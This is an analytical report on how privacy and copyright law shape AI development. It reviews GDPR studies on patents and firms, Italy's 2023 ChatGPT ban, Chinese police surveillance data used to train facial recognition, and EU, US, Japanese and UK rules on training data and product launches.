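Established firms seem to have changed what they worked on. A study of German firms, which Martin and von Grafenstein summarise, found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Sales from products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8 per cent, while sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 per cent. Both shifts are small, but they would add up if they continued. The effect looks larger in industries that need health data. Koski (2025) found in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* that the world's biggest pharmaceutical and biotechnology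 investors significantly cut research spending in the years after stricter privacy laws came in.

### AI patents

Patents come closest to a direct measure of AI development in these studies, and the results conflict. In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) counted some 560,000 AI patents from 48 countries at the US patent office for the years 2000 to 2019. They estimate that after the GDPR, the number of AI patents EU countries produced each year fell by 10.8 per cent relative to other countries. They report consistent results for AI publications and AI companies.

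The weak point is that Yoon and colleagues count the GDPR as beginning in 2011, when EU officials restarted the reform of their data protection rules. That was five years before the law was final and seven before it applied. They argue that inventors look ahead, and they report that the effect also holds with a start date of 2016 or 2018. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign of firms preparing early, and they cite a survey in which only 10 per cent of firms expected to comply before May 2018. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, took off from about 2012 with heavy American investment, so the comparison may reflect that growth instead of the GDPR.

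Another result is also a reason for caution. Yoon and colleagues report that EU countries with low scores for "indulgence", a measure of how freely a culture lets people enjoy themselves, produced about 103 per cent fewer patents, which is impossible. They read a difference in logarithms as a percentage, and the correct figure is about 64 per cent.

*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorts AI patent applications from 57 countries, filed between 2010 and 2021, by how much data each method needs. Deep learning needs a lot, while rule-based systems and models trained on synthetic data need less. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to the EU market filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift, which fits Goldfarb and Trefler's expectation that strict privacy law mainly hampers domestic companies.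 Total AI patenting in the EU also fell, and established firms strengthened their position.

The effects look small. Martin and von Grafenstein report 1.6 per cent more data-saving patents, 1.5 per cent fewer data-intensive ones and 1.1 per cent fewer AI patents overall. However, a passage quoted in the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* describes the shift as about 1 per cent "in absolute terms". If that means percentage points, the relative change could be considerably larger. Either way, American companies stayed far ahead in data-saving AI too. Scarce data pushed European firms to innovate, as Porter and van der Linde would predict, but it had not given them a lead by 2021.

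Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reach the opposite conclusion from applications to the European Patent Office. AI patents from the EU grew by 97.9 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021, compared with 78.6 per cent for the United States. They built this comparison around the AI Act, but the European Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021 and it bound nobody that year, so the comparison does not measure the cost of complying with a rule. It shows that European AI patenting was still growing fast three years after the GDPR took effect.

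One test of the GDPR's effects covers patents in computer security and cryptography, which protect data. The number of these patents grew by 22.6 per cent in the EU and 47.4 per cent in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, growth was higher in the EU, at 70.9 per cent compared with 44.2 per cent. Neither comparison measures what happened to AI, which uses data instead of protecting it.

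Tomić and Dragičević also calculate that strict regulation explains less than 2 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. Divided capital markets, public research money and the mix of industries explain far more. But their index of strictness measures general rules on business and competition, so we can learn little from the result about privacy law.

*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis, found no significant effect on AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands compared with Canada and Israel. It may understate the effect because Israel's privacy law is about as strict as the GDPR, which is why Yoon and colleagues left Israel out of their comparison group.

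The estimates range from no effect to a fall of about a tenth, and the one with the soundest design is probably nearer to zero. Patents are an imperfect guide to the most advanced AI, because leading laboratories keep much of their training work secret. None of these studies counts the models companies trained or measures how good they were.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy restricted the use of AI, rather than the data that goes into it, for about four weeks in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting that data to train models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it in late April.

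David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. They used data on more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period Italians made more use of tools that get around internet blocks, so the recovery partly reflects people evading the ban.

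Kreitmeir and Raschky later repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 users and found more mixed results. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a lasting ban, especially as coding tools have become much more capable since 2023. The study also measures harm to Italian users of AI, not to its American developer.

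### What carries over to AI developers

For an ordinary firm, data is a minor expense, and it can absorb a surcharge of 22 per cent. An AI developer may instead be unable to use some data lawfully at all. Martin and von Grafenstein argue that legal uncertainty and apparent prohibitions block the use of data more than cost does. Demirer and colleagues find that firms cannot easily replace data with processing, so extra chips would not make up for an AI developer's missing records. But many kinds of training material, such as computer code or readings from machines, contain little personal data, so the law is likely to hamper a medical AI company far more than one that builds coding tools.

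A growing share of German companies say that the GDPR obstructs their use of AI. In a 2024 survey by Bitkom, the digital industry's association, whose members have an interest in looser rules, 52 per cent said so, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. The research institute ZEW put the share at 24 per cent that year, up from 13 per cent in 2020. Both surveys record opinions, and a company may blame the law for a project that would have failed anyway. Most of the studies with comparison groups end by 2021, before chatbots made AI a concern for ordinary firms, so they don't show whether the effect has grown.

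The burden also falls more heavily on small firms. Demirer and colleagues estimate a surcharge of 28.6 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14 per cent for the largest. Established companies can also ask their own customers for data. When one well-known company had to ask again for consent, the share of customers who agreed to some data collection rose from 57 to 72 per cent, but only 3.5 per cent agreed to the third-party sharing that start-ups depend on when they need to buy data.

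The closest parallel in AI comes from California, which restricted trade in personal data. In *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data*, Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2022) studied how companies that sell voice assistants and similar products fared afterwards. Those with large stores of their own data pulled ahead in customer satisfaction and profits, and invested more. Many of the companies with the most data are American, so a European law that favours established firms can help Europe's rivals even though they must also comply with it.

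Large American firms have also gained less directly. The GDPR created a market for compliance software, which American suppliers came to dominate. Cao and Kretschmer (2025), in *Regulation as opportunity*, found that big American financial companies with more business in Europe later invested more in AI, apparently because the law had forced them to organise their data. The study covered only 11 companies. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that these firms benefited from both European discipline over their data and American freedom to use it.

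*Tracing Out International Data Flow* (Quan, 2023) found that the EU's share of sales at data-intensive American firms fell by 8 per cent after the GDPR. It also tried to estimate what privacy is worth to consumers, which the other studies leave out. A country that weakens its privacy law to help its AI companies takes that value away from its residents. Demirer and colleagues' figure of €18.1 billion a year comes to about €53 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the euro area. Residents who value the protection at more than that would lose from its repeal, even if production became cheaper.

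## Firm-level studies: government surveillance data and Chinese AI companies

The European studies look at a law that made data harder to use. China is nearly the opposite case, because its government collects data that no company could gather and lets selected companies work with it. Police forces film the streets and hire private firms to recognise the faces, and the firms use the video to train their algorithms. Goldfarb and Trefler expected that privileged access to government records could favour domestic firms. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured how much this access helped.

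### Matching companies to police contracts

Facial-recognition algorithms need many pictures of the same face from different angles, which Chinese police have. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province hired a company to build a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that the government was the biggest source of data for firms like theirs.

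The three economists listed 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched for them in almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts in which the police or another public security agency hired one of these companies. Only 1,095 of the companies won any contract.

Chinese companies must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the economists could count each company's products. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a model to sort the rest by type of customer. They classed a system for monitoring traffic as government software and one for recognising shoppers as commercial.

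To estimate how much video each contract gave access to, the researchers counted the high-resolution cameras that government bodies in the same prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had already bought. They divided this by the number of residents, then classed contracts above the median as data-rich and the rest as data-scarce.

The analysis uses a triple-difference method, which compares companies before and after their first police contract, companies that have a contract with those that don't yet have one, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. After allowing for trends that affected all the companies, a company had released about 5.8 more commercial products three years after a data-scarce contract than just before it, and about 7.7 more after a data-rich one. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data. Any police contract may bring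 money, prestige and useful contacts, but comparing the two kinds of contract removes the effects they have in common.

The effect was about one additional product after a year, stayed between 0.5 and 1.2 for the next 18 months and then rose to 1.9 at three years, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a 20.2 per cent increase, relative to the nine or so commercial products that a typical company had made before its contract. Relative to the 5.8 new products that followed a data-scarce contract, the increase is about a third.

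### One dataset, two markets

Data-rich police contracts led to 2.9 more government software products as well as the 1.9 additional commercial ones. The contracts could have reduced commercial output, because engineers who are building a system for the police can't build one for a supermarket at the same time.

The explanation is economies of scope, which exist when one company can make two products more cheaply than two companies could because the products share an input. An algorithm that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a customer around a shop, whereas an hour an engineer spends on one product can't also be spent on another. Yang told Harvard Magazine that "the same algorithm can be applied in multiple places at the same time" (*Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, 2022).

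Companies with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and transmitting data, so they might have benefited indirectly by learning to manage large datasets. But when the economists allowed for how much of this software each company had made before its contract, the contracts' effect on commercial AI barely changed. They concluded that the data and the algorithms trained on it mattered directly.

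### Objections

The economist Matilde Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, questioned the camera measure in an early draft of their paper. If Harbin had 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, and Daqing had 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras, Daqing would count as richer in data because it has more cameras per person, even though Harbin's cameras film more people. Beraja and colleagues answer that an algorithm learns best from seeing the same faces repeatedly, which depends on how densely cameras cover a population. They also repeated the analysis with the total number of cameras and got the same result.

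Bombardini's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that police forces that invest heavily in cameras may also be good at picking companies that are about to grow. Beraja and colleagues found no difference in growth between the two groups before the contracts. They also controlled for each company's age, funding and earlier output, and got similar results when they left out Beijing and Shanghai or contracts in a company's home province. These checks address the concern that some companies were already growing faster, but not the concern that police forces spotted potential before it showed in the records.

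Their own summary table contradicts one of their arguments against this kind of selection. As a further check, they compared police contracts with contracts from bodies such as schools and banks, and again found a larger effect where there was more data. They argue that selection can't explain both results, because companies with police contracts had more capital than those with other contracts, while companies with data-rich police contracts had less than those with data-scarce ones. But in the table, the companies with data-rich contracts had more capital, at $35.3 million on average compared with $19.9 million.

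Bombardini also noticed that in the draft, commercial and government software increased by almost the same amount at almost the same time. She took this to imply that companies could share everything between the two markets immediately, and suggested testing whether the effect was smaller for companies that also made other products, such as medical software. The published paper doesn't report that test. The similar timing could also result from sorting errors. The model identified the customer correctly only 72 per cent of the time, and government software misclassified as commercial would create a false commercial effect. The economists report that the model was very accurate on government software and tended to put doubtful commercial products in a general category, so the error is probably small.

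Even if the estimate is right, the effect on the industry as a whole may be small. Only 387 companies had a data-rich first police contract, and 1.9 extra products each comes to about 700. That is less than 2 per cent of the more than 40,000 commercial products made by the companies in the study. This rough calculation leaves out the data that came with data-scarce contracts and gives a major product the same weight as a trivial one. The study also compares companies within China, so it can't show how far behind or ahead of foreign rivals they would have been without police data.

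### Unrest and exports

The same group then studied why the police buy this technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both, the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and from protests elsewhere in China, and found a larger effect.

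The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually favours unrest led to about a quarter less of it in places that already had one standard deviation more police AI. Bombardini called the loss of freedom and privacy the "elephant in the (Zoom) room". Much of this loss falls on people who never dealt with the companies, which makes it an externality.

In the two years after a first police contract in a restive prefecture, a company made about ten more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of them were commercial. These companies also made 9.8 more products than companies that won contracts from bodies such as hospitals and schools in equally restive places. After the economists controlled for company size and contract value, the gap fell to 4.0, and the margin of error included zero. When they used only predicted unrest, the gap was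 still about four and was statistically significant.

Beraja and colleagues think this comparison controls for too much, because larger contracts are one way police work helps a company. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure the full effect of police contracts. But a government can spend money on AI without weakening anyone's privacy, so the part of the gain that comes from money isn't due to lax privacy rules.

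Police contracts in restive places also made companies 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Only about 1 per cent of companies with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the increase is large, but the estimate depends on a small number of companies.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, used mostly company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 surveillance AI export deals worldwide between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Of the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

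They also compared these deals with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots and genomic products. Most exporting countries are about 36 percentage points less likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than to sell it other advanced goods, while China is about 12 points more likely. The study uses the difference between the two, 47.4 points, as its measure of China's advantage. This shows that China is unusually specialised in surveillance AI, but not that its products are better or that it sells much more than the United States.

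Chinese surveillance AI was also 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to China's other advanced exports. American sales showed no such pattern. So some of China's lead may come from selling to governments that want to control their citizens, and from experience serving a government that does the same at home. The economists also list subsidies and incentives for training AI specialists among the possible causes. Germany, despite its strict privacy law, came second in the narrower category of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158.

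### How long Chinese companies led in accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well facial-recognition algorithms from around the world find a person in a large database. In 2019 Microsoft and Japan's NEC topped several categories, and China's Yitu and SenseTime were at or near the top in some, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. By April 2022 SenseTime and another Chinese company, CloudWalk, led the overall ranking, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. *AI-tocracy* cites a NIST ranking in which Chinese companies held the top four places.

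Others soon caught up. In February 2023 the French company Idemia was the most accurate in a search of 12 million police photographs, finding the right person 99.88 per cent of the time, while CloudWalk, SenseTime and NEC led other categories, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) named SenseTime, NEC and Idemia among six standout companies. In August 2026 Idemia said that it ranked first in most of the scenarios NIST tested (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026).

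On this evidence, Chinese companies were clearly ahead for a year or two, then shared the lead with a company based in the EU. The best algorithms miss about one face in a thousand, so small differences in accuracy may matter less to customers than price. China's export deals are therefore better evidence of a national advantage than its companies' rankings.

### Whether weak privacy explains the lead

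All the companies in these studies worked under the same national privacy law, but their police customers had different amounts of video. The studies therefore estimate what happens when a government buys AI and supplies data with it, and they provide no direct evidence of what happens when a country has no privacy law. A country with lax rules but few cameras would have little video to share.

Still, weak privacy protection probably made the policy possible. The police had to be able to film people in public on a huge scale and pass the video to companies, and the companies had to be free to use what they learned from it for other customers. A strict rule could have blocked any of these steps, but the commercial effect would depend on which one. Beraja and colleagues treat shared data and shared algorithms as having the same effect, so if a rule barred a company from keeping the video but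 let it keep the algorithm it trained on the video, most of the commercial gain could survive.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman ask in their conclusion whether societies with weaker privacy norms might have an advantage in AI, but leave the question open. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), they concluded that governments may be justified in supplying data when economies of scope are strong and citizens' privacy concerns are limited. They also warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may draw resources away from other work.

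Other governments hold data that companies want, such as medical records and satellite images. A government can release satellite images without filming its citizens, and it can let companies train on medical records under supervision without letting them keep the records. These policies could produce economies of scope with much less harm to privacy, but nobody has measured whether the gains would be as large as those from surveillance data.

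### How strict Chinese rules are now

All the contracts in the first study predate China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. The law treats facial data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent to process it. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its annual turnover, compared with 4 per cent under the GDPR.

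The law also restricts images from cameras in public places to public security uses, unless the people in them separately consent to another use. On paper, this forbids a company from training shop software on police video. But the rule doesn't mention algorithms that a company has trained for the police and then adapts for a shop, and most of the gain may come from these.

The law is less strict on government bodies than on companies. Government bodies don't have to tell people that their data is being processed if doing so would interfere with the bodies' duties. If they break the law, their superiors can order them to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible, but the bodies don't face the fines that companies do.

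Regulators have enforced the law against companies, sometimes harshly. In July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violations that included illegally collecting 107 million passengers' facial-recognition records. Didi had angered the authorities a year earlier by listing its shares in New York, so the fine is better evidence of what regulators can do than of what an ordinary company should expect.

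Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Developers must use training data from lawful sources and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. An earlier draft would have required them to guarantee the data's accuracy, but the final version only requires effective measures to improve its quality. The rules exempt systems not offered to the public in China, so they mostly affect product releases rather than research.

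Rules specific to facial recognition took effect in China in June 2025. A company must have a specific purpose and a real need to use the technology, and it can't make facial recognition the only way for people to prove their identity if another method would work as well. It may not put face-scanning equipment in places such as hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. Once it stores the facial data of 100,000 people, it must register with the authorities.

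China's strictest rules on face data don't apply to research or to training algorithms, the stage at which developers gain most from the data, though the privacy law still does. China is therefore stricter with a hotel that scans its guests' faces than the claim about lax rules implies, and more permissive with a company that trains the software. An American hotel may face fewer rules than a Chinese one, depending on the state.

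In November 2026 China announced further AI legislation, but this doesn't change what companies may do until it becomes law.

### From faces to language models

Language models learn mainly from text, much of it from the public web, and street cameras don't produce text. A police force has a near-monopoly on video of millions of people walking past its cameras, but a government has no such control over books, websites and computer code. The biggest legal questions about text concern copyright and web data, not surveillance.

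Surveillance may even make text less useful for training AI. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that AI trained on data from a fearful population learns from evasive and censored signals. The argument concerns systems that predict behaviour, but it applies more to writing than to faces, because people who know that the police are watching may change what they write while their faces stay the same.

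The companies behind China's best-known language models did not become prominent through facial recognition for the police. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's founder was a language-model researcher. If surveillance data gave Chinese companies a broad lead in AI, the companies with the most of it should have led in language models too.

Economies of scope do carry over, since a model that a company builds for a government office can also serve its business customers. But that advantage comes from having a large customer and doesn't require anyone to give up privacy. The finding about data is more likely to apply to systems that need records developers can only get from the state, such as medical AI, or that learn from video of streets, such as driverless cars.

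## Comparing the law: training data and product launches

Developers train chatbots on books, articles, computer code and online posts, and two kinds of law govern that material. Data protection law applies when a text is about identifiable people, and copyright law applies when somebody owns the wording. Both can apply to a newspaper interview, so a developer that copies the open web has to comply with each. The rules differ between the EU, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

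### Personal data

The GDPR has no special rule for training AI. A developer that scrapes the web can't ask millions of people for consent, so it usually relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires the purpose to be lawful, the data to be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned not to outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that training could meet these conditions. It also warned that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous, and that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful too. Data about health, religion or politics, which is common in scraped text, is harder to justify.

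The UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, and its regulator also sees legitimate interests as the most likely legal basis for scraping. Japan lets companies collect most personal data without consent if they state the purpose, but requires consent for sensitive data such as medical histories. In June 2023 the Japanese regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without permission.

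The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and California's, the best-known state law, does not cover most information that is already public. A platform can usually train on its users' posts if its terms of service say so. Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI the right to train on its users' posts, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American regulators step in mainly when a company breaks its own promises. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms trained on users' pictures, after the company kept photos it had promised to erase.

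### Meta's eleven months

In May 2024 Meta began telling Europeans that from 26 June it would train its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, as it already did with American posts. On 6 June noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed complaints in 11 countries. It argued that Meta needed people's consent and would be unable to remove their data from a model afterwards. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its European headquarters is in Dublin. The regulator never issued a formal order. Meta called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation".

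The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position, and the Board responded with the December opinion. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. On 21 May the Irish regulator said the company had made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, given people more time to object, and added filters to remove identifying details.

A German consumer group then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that training needed large amounts of data which nobody could reliably anonymise, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. The posts were already public, and users could object or make them private. The court was ruling on an urgent application, so its decision did not settle the law for good.

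Training began on 27 May 2025, 335 days later than Meta had first planned. Regulators spent about six months of that time agreeing on an opinion. Meta then took four months to announce its new plan and gave users six weeks' notice.

The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection law is nearly the same as the EU's. Meta paused in both places at the same time. It announced in September 2024, after three months, that it would resume in the UK, but took ten months to do so in the EU. Most of the extra delay in the EU therefore came from how regulators applied the law and from the need for national authorities to agree, rather than from the text of the GDPR.

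The pause probably had little effect on Meta's position against its rivals. Meta kept training on posts from other countries, but its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Anthropic, which owns no social network, built stronger models. Meta did argue that its models needed European posts to learn local dialects and humour, so European users may have had a slightly worse product for a while.

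### Copyrighted works

Japan's law has a reputation as the most permissive. Since 2019 it has let anyone, including a company, use a copyrighted work without permission if the aim is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments in it. Extracting statistical patterns from a novel to train a model generally qualifies. But the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and the UK Government's report describes official Japanese guidance that narrows the exception further. Under that guidance, the exception does not cover datasets sold for analysis, systems that look up works and generate something similar, or material that a site protects by technical means, including a robots.txt file, which lists the pages web crawlers should not visit.

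The EU's 2019 copyright directive has one exception for scientific research and a general one for anyone who copies works to find patterns in them. Both require lawful access. Copyright owners can opt out of the general exception, but for works online they must do so in a machine-readable form. A website owner therefore has ways of keeping its text out of training in both the EU and Japan, and the two differ less than their reputations suggest.

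European courts are still working out what the general exception covers. In 2025 a Munich court held, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, that a model which reproduced song lyrics had memorised them. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his view in that court's first case about generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the exception generally permits training. However, he thinks a chatbot that fetches a news article to answer a question may infringe the publisher's rights, for example if it gets round a paywall or repeats so much of the wording that the reader no longer needs the article.

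The judges don't have to follow the Advocate General. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he warned that some of his views on such questions were provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The competition lawyer Thibault Schrepel objects to the opinion's assumptions about the market. He counts 34 of them, 18 without a source (Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). The main assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google.

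American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. By March 2026, copyright owners had reportedly brought more than 70 cases involving AI.

Two US district court rulings in June 2025 favoured AI training but were tied to their own facts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Koopman's *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* (2026) describes the settlement as a record. In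 *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence that its models hurt their sales, but he suggested that better evidence could win a later case.

In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled the other way. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court found that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross had already closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

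Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees a threat to chatbot makers, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Ross also competed directly with the database it had used for training, whereas general chatbots seldom compete so plainly with their sources. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that the question was still open on 5 November 2026.

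The UK is the strictest of the four. Its exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a model usually needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed a broad exception with an opt-out, close to the EU's. The proposal received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected it. Many creators thought an opt-out would be impractical, while some AI companies thought it would leave Britain stricter than its competitors. On 18 March 2026 the government dropped the proposal as its preferred option and said it would not change the law until it had better evidence. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee complained that ministers had still not said what they would do (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

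British copyright law applies only to copying in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the High Court found no evidence that its image model contained copies of Getty's pictures, so the model was not an infringing copy, even though people in Britain could use it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

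| | Personal data | Copyrighted works | Still open in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed if the developer passes the legitimate-interests tests; people can object | Allowed with lawful access unless the owner opts out | How far the exception covers memorised works and chatbot answers |
| US | Few general limits; some state laws; companies must keep their promises | Depends on fair use | Whether training a chatbot is fair use |
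| Japan | Mostly allowed with a stated purpose; consent for sensitive data | Allowed unless it unreasonably harms the owner | What counts as unreasonable harm |
| UK | Much as in the EU | Licence usually needed for commercial training | Whether a model trained abroad can infringe |

### Products that came late to the EU

European users have also had to wait for finished products. The table lists prominent cases from 2023 to 2025.

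| Product | First launch | EU launch | Lag | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Irish regulator asked for information, which cost about a month; the rest was Google's timetable |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | No known request from a regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Meta held it back, citing the pause in training |
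| Google's AI summaries in search | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months | No known request from a regulator |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | September 2024 | Licence shut out EU companies | None given | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | OpenAI's timetable; the UK waited too |

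Bard is the only product whose launch regulators demonstrably delayed. In June 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission said that Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week without properly briefing the commission, and the launch came a month later. Italy's order against ChatGPT interrupted a service that had already launched.

In the other cases the company decided to wait, but the law may still have been partly responsible. A company that risks a fine of 4 per cent of its turnover may sensibly hold a product back until its lawyers are satisfied. It may also do so to put pressure on lawmakers, and outsiders can rarely tell which. One clue is whether the company later launched under the same rules. Meta said in June 2024 that without training on local information its assistant would be "second-rate" in Europe. It launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before it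 began training on Europeans' posts, so the pause in training had not made a launch impossible.

Apple's delay concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals, and has little to do with tolerance of harm to third parties. Apple said opening its systems could weaken its users' security, and in September 2025 it called for the law's repeal. Meta was campaigning too, and two months after announcing that it would withhold its Llama image models, it joined other companies in an open letter urging the EU to clarify its rules on AI training.

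The UK Government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a survey by a trade body for small technology companies. Nearly 60 per cent of the EU and UK developers surveyed reported launch delays, and more than a third said they had cut or downgraded features to comply with regulations. The answers don't show which rules were responsible.

Late launches hurt European customers, who get useful tools months after their American competitors. American developers benefit less, because they lose European sales while they wait. The delays may even have helped a European company compete. The French company Mistral released its chatbot in February 2024, when Europeans couldn't yet use the Claude chatbot, though this did not make Mistral a leader.

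### Whether permissive law predicts strong models

Permissive copyright law is not enough to produce a leading AI developer. Japan relaxed its law almost four years before ChatGPT appeared, and it still has no developer near the frontier. Singapore went further, with an exception that covers commercial training and even protects a company that unknowingly used pirated copies, but it has no leading model maker either.

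The UK's falling share of the world's notable AI models is not clear evidence that strict law drives developers out, because copyright law did not tighten as the share fell. According to the UK Government's assessment, companies based in the UK made about 11 per cent of these models in 2010–14, 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Copyright law became slightly looser in 2014, when it gained an exception for non-commercial research. The old rules may have started to matter more once models needed billions of documents, but the assessment also cites a shortage of compute and high energy costs.

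British officials know of no frontier model trained in a UK data centre. Large AI companies told officials that they train their models elsewhere, usually in the United States. Yet people in Britain help to build frontier models by designing systems and running experiments that involve no copying of protected works, and this work added about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. Strict copyright law seems to have moved training abroad more than research. It is probably a bigger burden for small British companies that adapt existing models to a specialist task, because they can't easily move the work abroad.

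American companies did lead, but they copied without waiting for permission, argued fair use when somebody sued, and in some cases paid. While the courts took years to decide, the effect was much the same as tolerating the copying, whether or not any government had chosen to. Anthropic could afford its $1.5 billion settlement, which was less than 1 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company that week. Being sued was enough to ruin Ross. A rule that developers can break and pay for later suits countries with rich investors, so a poorer country that copied America's legal uncertainty would not get the same result.

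Developers answer that none of this would have been possible without the data. OpenAI told the British Parliament that nobody could build today's best models without copyrighted works, and Lehane's 2025 warning about China relied on the same claim. They have a point, because copyright covers most modern writing and a model trained only on old books would know little of the present. In 2025 researchers trained small models on eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and roughly matched the performance of Meta's small models from two years earlier, an impressive result but still far from the frontier.

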